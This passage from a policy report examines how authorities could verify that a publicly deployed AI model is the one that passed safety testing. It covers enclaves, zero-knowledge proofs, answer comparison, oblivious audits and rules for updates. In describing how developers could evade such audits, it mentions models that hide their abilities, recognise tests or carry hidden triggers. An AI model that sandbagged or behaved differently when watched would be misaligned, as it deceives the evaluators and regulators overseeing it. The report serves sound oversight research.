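The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the two processors without enclaves. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the graphics processor.

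Most of the extra cost comes from the ordinary processor that this type of enclave requires, and little from the protection itself. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected use. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured a much smaller overhead by running a similar model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without its protection. Protection reduced tokens per second by about 3 per cent with 64 requests at once and about 15 per cent with a single request. They measured only the slowdown in answering questions, without the rest of the audit protocol.

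### Gaps in the chain

Because the prototype has limited memory, the tested model can differ from the released one. In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the model by quantising it and signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. The developer could then release the full version after testing only the compressed one, using the result as an approximation. But the more precise model in the table answered 7.5 percentage points more of the knowledge questions correctly, although part of that difference came from other settings. If a permit required a score below 55 per cent on dangerous knowledge, a gap like this could let a developer pass with the compressed version and release a full version that would have failed.

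Enclaves also have to withstand attacks by the company that owns the building they are in. Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia's protection is not designed to stop advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips have not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security. Researchers have already broken into enclaves on other processors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the protocol separately on several manufacturers' hardware. Faking a result would then require defeating every system the verifier relied on, but defeating any one would be enough to steal the model or the test.

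The developer could also run unprotected servers alongside the protected ones. A permit would therefore have to require a signed statement with every answer, and somebody would have to check a sample of those statements.

The hash covers only what the designers include in it. Bicakci's system, designed for AI that helps score grant applications, includes the prompt template and scoring rules as well as the model. A hash could also cover a chatbot's filters and hidden instructions. Outside tools are harder to cover, because a hash can include the code that calls a search engine but not the pages the search engine will return next month.

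### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the tested weights, a string that fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it produces a mathematical proof that those weights give that answer to the customer's question. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation.

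Producing the proof is the computationally demanding part. In April 2026 Bicakci judged the computation prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of weights, and considered the method a medium-to-long-term alternative to enclaves. The time and memory needed depend heavily on the model's design, the length of the text and the way the proof represents numbers. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower.

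An authority could reduce the cost by requesting proofs for only a few answers, chosen at random after the developer has given them. If the developer used another model for 20 per cent of its answers, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of those with a probability of about 99 per cent (1 − 0.8²⁰). But somebody would first have to make even a single proof affordable for a large model.

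### Comparing answers from outside

Outsiders can also compare a public service's answers with those of the tested model, which requires no special hardware. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and found that subtle substitutions defeat most of them:

- *Writing style.* In earlier work, trained classifiers told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. They were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, when they had to distinguish a model from its quantised version.
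- *Asking the model what it is.* Models rarely gave their size correctly, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity misled many of them.
- *A statistical test of the outputs.* When the provider replaced 20 per cent of a large model's answers with those of the quantised version, the test detected this no more often than chance would.
- *Benchmark scores.* Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a standard knowledge test and 77.8 per cent after quantisation. A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send them to the right model.
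- *Exact comparison.* Even with randomness switched off, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy of the same model.

The strongest software evidence came from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. But the auditor needs its own copy of the model to check the provider's probabilities against, and the provider can stop publishing them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a provider determined to swap the model.

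*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that is good at detecting a complete swap. It involves repeatedly asking a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the most common choices differ between models. Suppose the tested model chose the number 7 in 400 of 1,000 tries, and the public service chooses it in 10 of 50. If both were the same model, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 comparisons (*p* ≈ 0.005).

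The method averages tan[π(0.5 − *p*)] over five such questions. Each term is zero when *p* is 0.5 and very large when *p* is tiny, so one revealing question can decide the result. In the example, if the other four questions each gave *p* = 0.5, the combined probability would be about 2.3 per cent, below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 current models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models whose costs they examined, the audit reached the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time with 250 requests, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. But the 16 were distinct models, so the result doesn't show that the method can detect light retraining or quantisation of the same model. A provider could also recognise the five questions and answer them with the tested model.

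The method was designed to catch resellers, so it treats the developer's own service as the trusted reference. For a permit, however, the developer is under suspicion, so testers would have to collect the reference answers during the official test and later compare them with the public service's answers.

A difference in the answers doesn't always mean a different model, either. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a similar test. It raised an alarm in 78 per cent of cases when the provider had swapped the underlying model, in 8 per cent when the provider had only slightly changed how random the answers were, and in 61 per cent when the same model got a very different amount of time to reason. A customer might call an alarm in the last case false, but an authority might want to know about the change, because reasoning time can affect what a model is able to do.

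### Hiding the audit questions among others

A provider that knows an auditor's questions can prepare special answers to them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. The regulators' search results then looked clean, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

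In an oblivious audit, the provider doesn't learn which answers the auditor reads. The two sides agree on a large pool of questions, and the provider answers all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically. The auditor then retrieves a random selection using private information retrieval. Suppose the pool has four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. It encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the provider. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, without decrypting anything. The sum is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. Retrieving an answer from a one-gibibyte database takes about 0.12 seconds.

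Godinot and colleagues apply this to a yes-or-no system, such as one that approves loans, and measure the gap *d* between the approval rates of two groups. The system passes if *d* is at most *ε*. In an ordinary audit, a cheating provider has to change at least (*d* − *ε*) × *n* answers, where *n* is the size of the smaller group in the audit. If the audit covers 400 people, split equally between the groups, and *d* exceeds *ε* by one percentage point, the provider needs to change only two answers.

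When the audit is a hidden sample from a larger pool, the provider can pass with probability 1 − *δ* by changing this many answers:

*m* = (*d* − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*)) × *N*

Here *N* is the size of the smaller group in the pool. With an equally divided pool of 2,000 and a 95 per cent chance of passing, *m* is 220. (This works only if *ε* is at least 0.21, because the provider can't reduce a gap below zero.)

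The paper presents this as a lower bound on the effort needed to cheat, but the proof shows only that 220 changes are enough. A provider that accepts a roughly even chance of passing would need to change about 10 of the 2,000 answers, or 0.5 per cent, the same share as two in 400.

The share matters because the auditor catches the provider by including some check questions. It already knows the public service's answers to these, for example because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer, so it notices if the provider changes one of those answers. The table gives the calculated chance of detection with 50 check questions.

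| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These figures come from the formulas, not from trials with real cheaters. In all seven comparisons in the paper, the square-root term is larger than *ε*, so the calculation assumes that the provider removes the entire gap from the pool, but only half of it in the ordinary audit. The chance of detection roughly doubles only if the provider is that cautious.

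The method also assumes that the pool represents real use and that the provider can't recognise the check questions. The method makes it riskier for a provider to give auditors different answers from those it gives the public, but it doesn't identify the model. Godinot and colleagues tested it only for checking whether systems that give yes-or-no answers treat groups equally. To use it on a chatbot, someone would first have to reduce each answer to a label such as "refused" or "answered".

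### Which methods are ready?

| Method | What a match shows | What the verifier has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of a downloaded file | The file is the tested model | The hash function | Ready |
| Enclave with attestation | The answer came from the tested model and software | The chip's manufacturer and its physical security | Works for small models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The answer came from the tested weights | The mathematics | Too expensive for large models |
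| Outside comparison | The two models behave alike on the questions asked | The reference answers | Usable, but a determined provider can evade it |
| Oblivious audit | The provider probably did not alter many answers | The pool and the check questions | Proof of concept |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to four years before an enclave could be used to prove that a developer had trained, tested and released the same model. They rated the feasibility as medium, partly because they were considering governments that try to deceive each other. A national authority that supervises a company may be able to accept weaker security. At the time, the protection on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip, which was an obstacle because large models need several.

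The newer evidence is encouraging but less specific. Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that running language models in enclaves was becoming practical. Microsoft offers a service with a public policy that lists the approved model, software and hidden instructions, and Anthropic has published its own technical approach. Neither shows that a frontier developer can attest every answer it gives to the public. Brundage and colleagues estimated that audits with hardware checks would come in late 2027 at the earliest.

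Scher and Thiergart suggest that, until then, an authority could send inspectors to watch the testing, or repeat part of it on the public service and see whether the scores agree.

### Which updates need a new test?

A strict rule would cancel the certificate whenever the hash changed. Correcting a typing error in the instructions would then require the same audit as a newly trained model, and a developer might delay an urgent security repair to avoid another audit.

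Exempting small changes would not be safe either. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, training on one correct answer restored the full performance of models that had been hiding their abilities. A small update can therefore greatly change how a model performs, and many updates that each look harmless can add up to a different system.

A more sensible rule would depend on what an update could do:

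| Update | Possible effect | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Faster server software, same weights | Small differences in answers | Repeat the fixed tests |
| Quantisation | Weaker abilities or safeguards | Repeat the fixed tests on the compressed version |
| Looser filters or new instructions | More harmful answers get through | Repeat the fixed tests and add new questions about the affected risks |
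| Any further training | New or restored abilities | Repeat the fixed tests and search again for dangerous abilities |
| New tools or wider permissions | The same model can do more | Assess the whole deployed system again |

For urgent security repairs, the authority could allow the release first and require the test within a few days.

Enclaves would make the fixed tests easy to repeat, since the auditor could reuse the encrypted test without sending anyone to the developer. But frequent testing would also give the developer more chances to pass by luck. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave publishes an attestation when it starts and another with the result. If both attestations had to go into the public log, an authority could look for tests that started but never produced a published result.

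The authority also needs to know about every update, including those the developer considers minor. Scher and Thiergart discuss cryptographically secure audit trails, which would record each change and could show that one model is a slightly altered version of another. They note that the problem of securing the hardware and software that keep such a record is still unsolved. With a reliable record, people other than the developer could judge whether a change was a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. Officials in China could also see how much a service had changed from the version in their register.

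### The right model and the wrong test

None of these methods shows that the test was adequate. Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision", only that the right model processed the right input in the right environment. An enclave can correctly run a test that leaves out the main danger, and the signature on the result will still be valid.

Scher and Thiergart expect making evaluations effective to be harder than making them secure. They see security as mostly a set of narrow technical tasks, but effectiveness as a long scientific project. Some dangers, for example, arise only when the model interacts with the outside world.

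A matching hash does not mean that the model behaves the same way in the test and in use. A model that recognises tests or has a hidden trigger can behave differently in the two settings with the same weights. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road, so comparing hashes would not have exposed the cheating.
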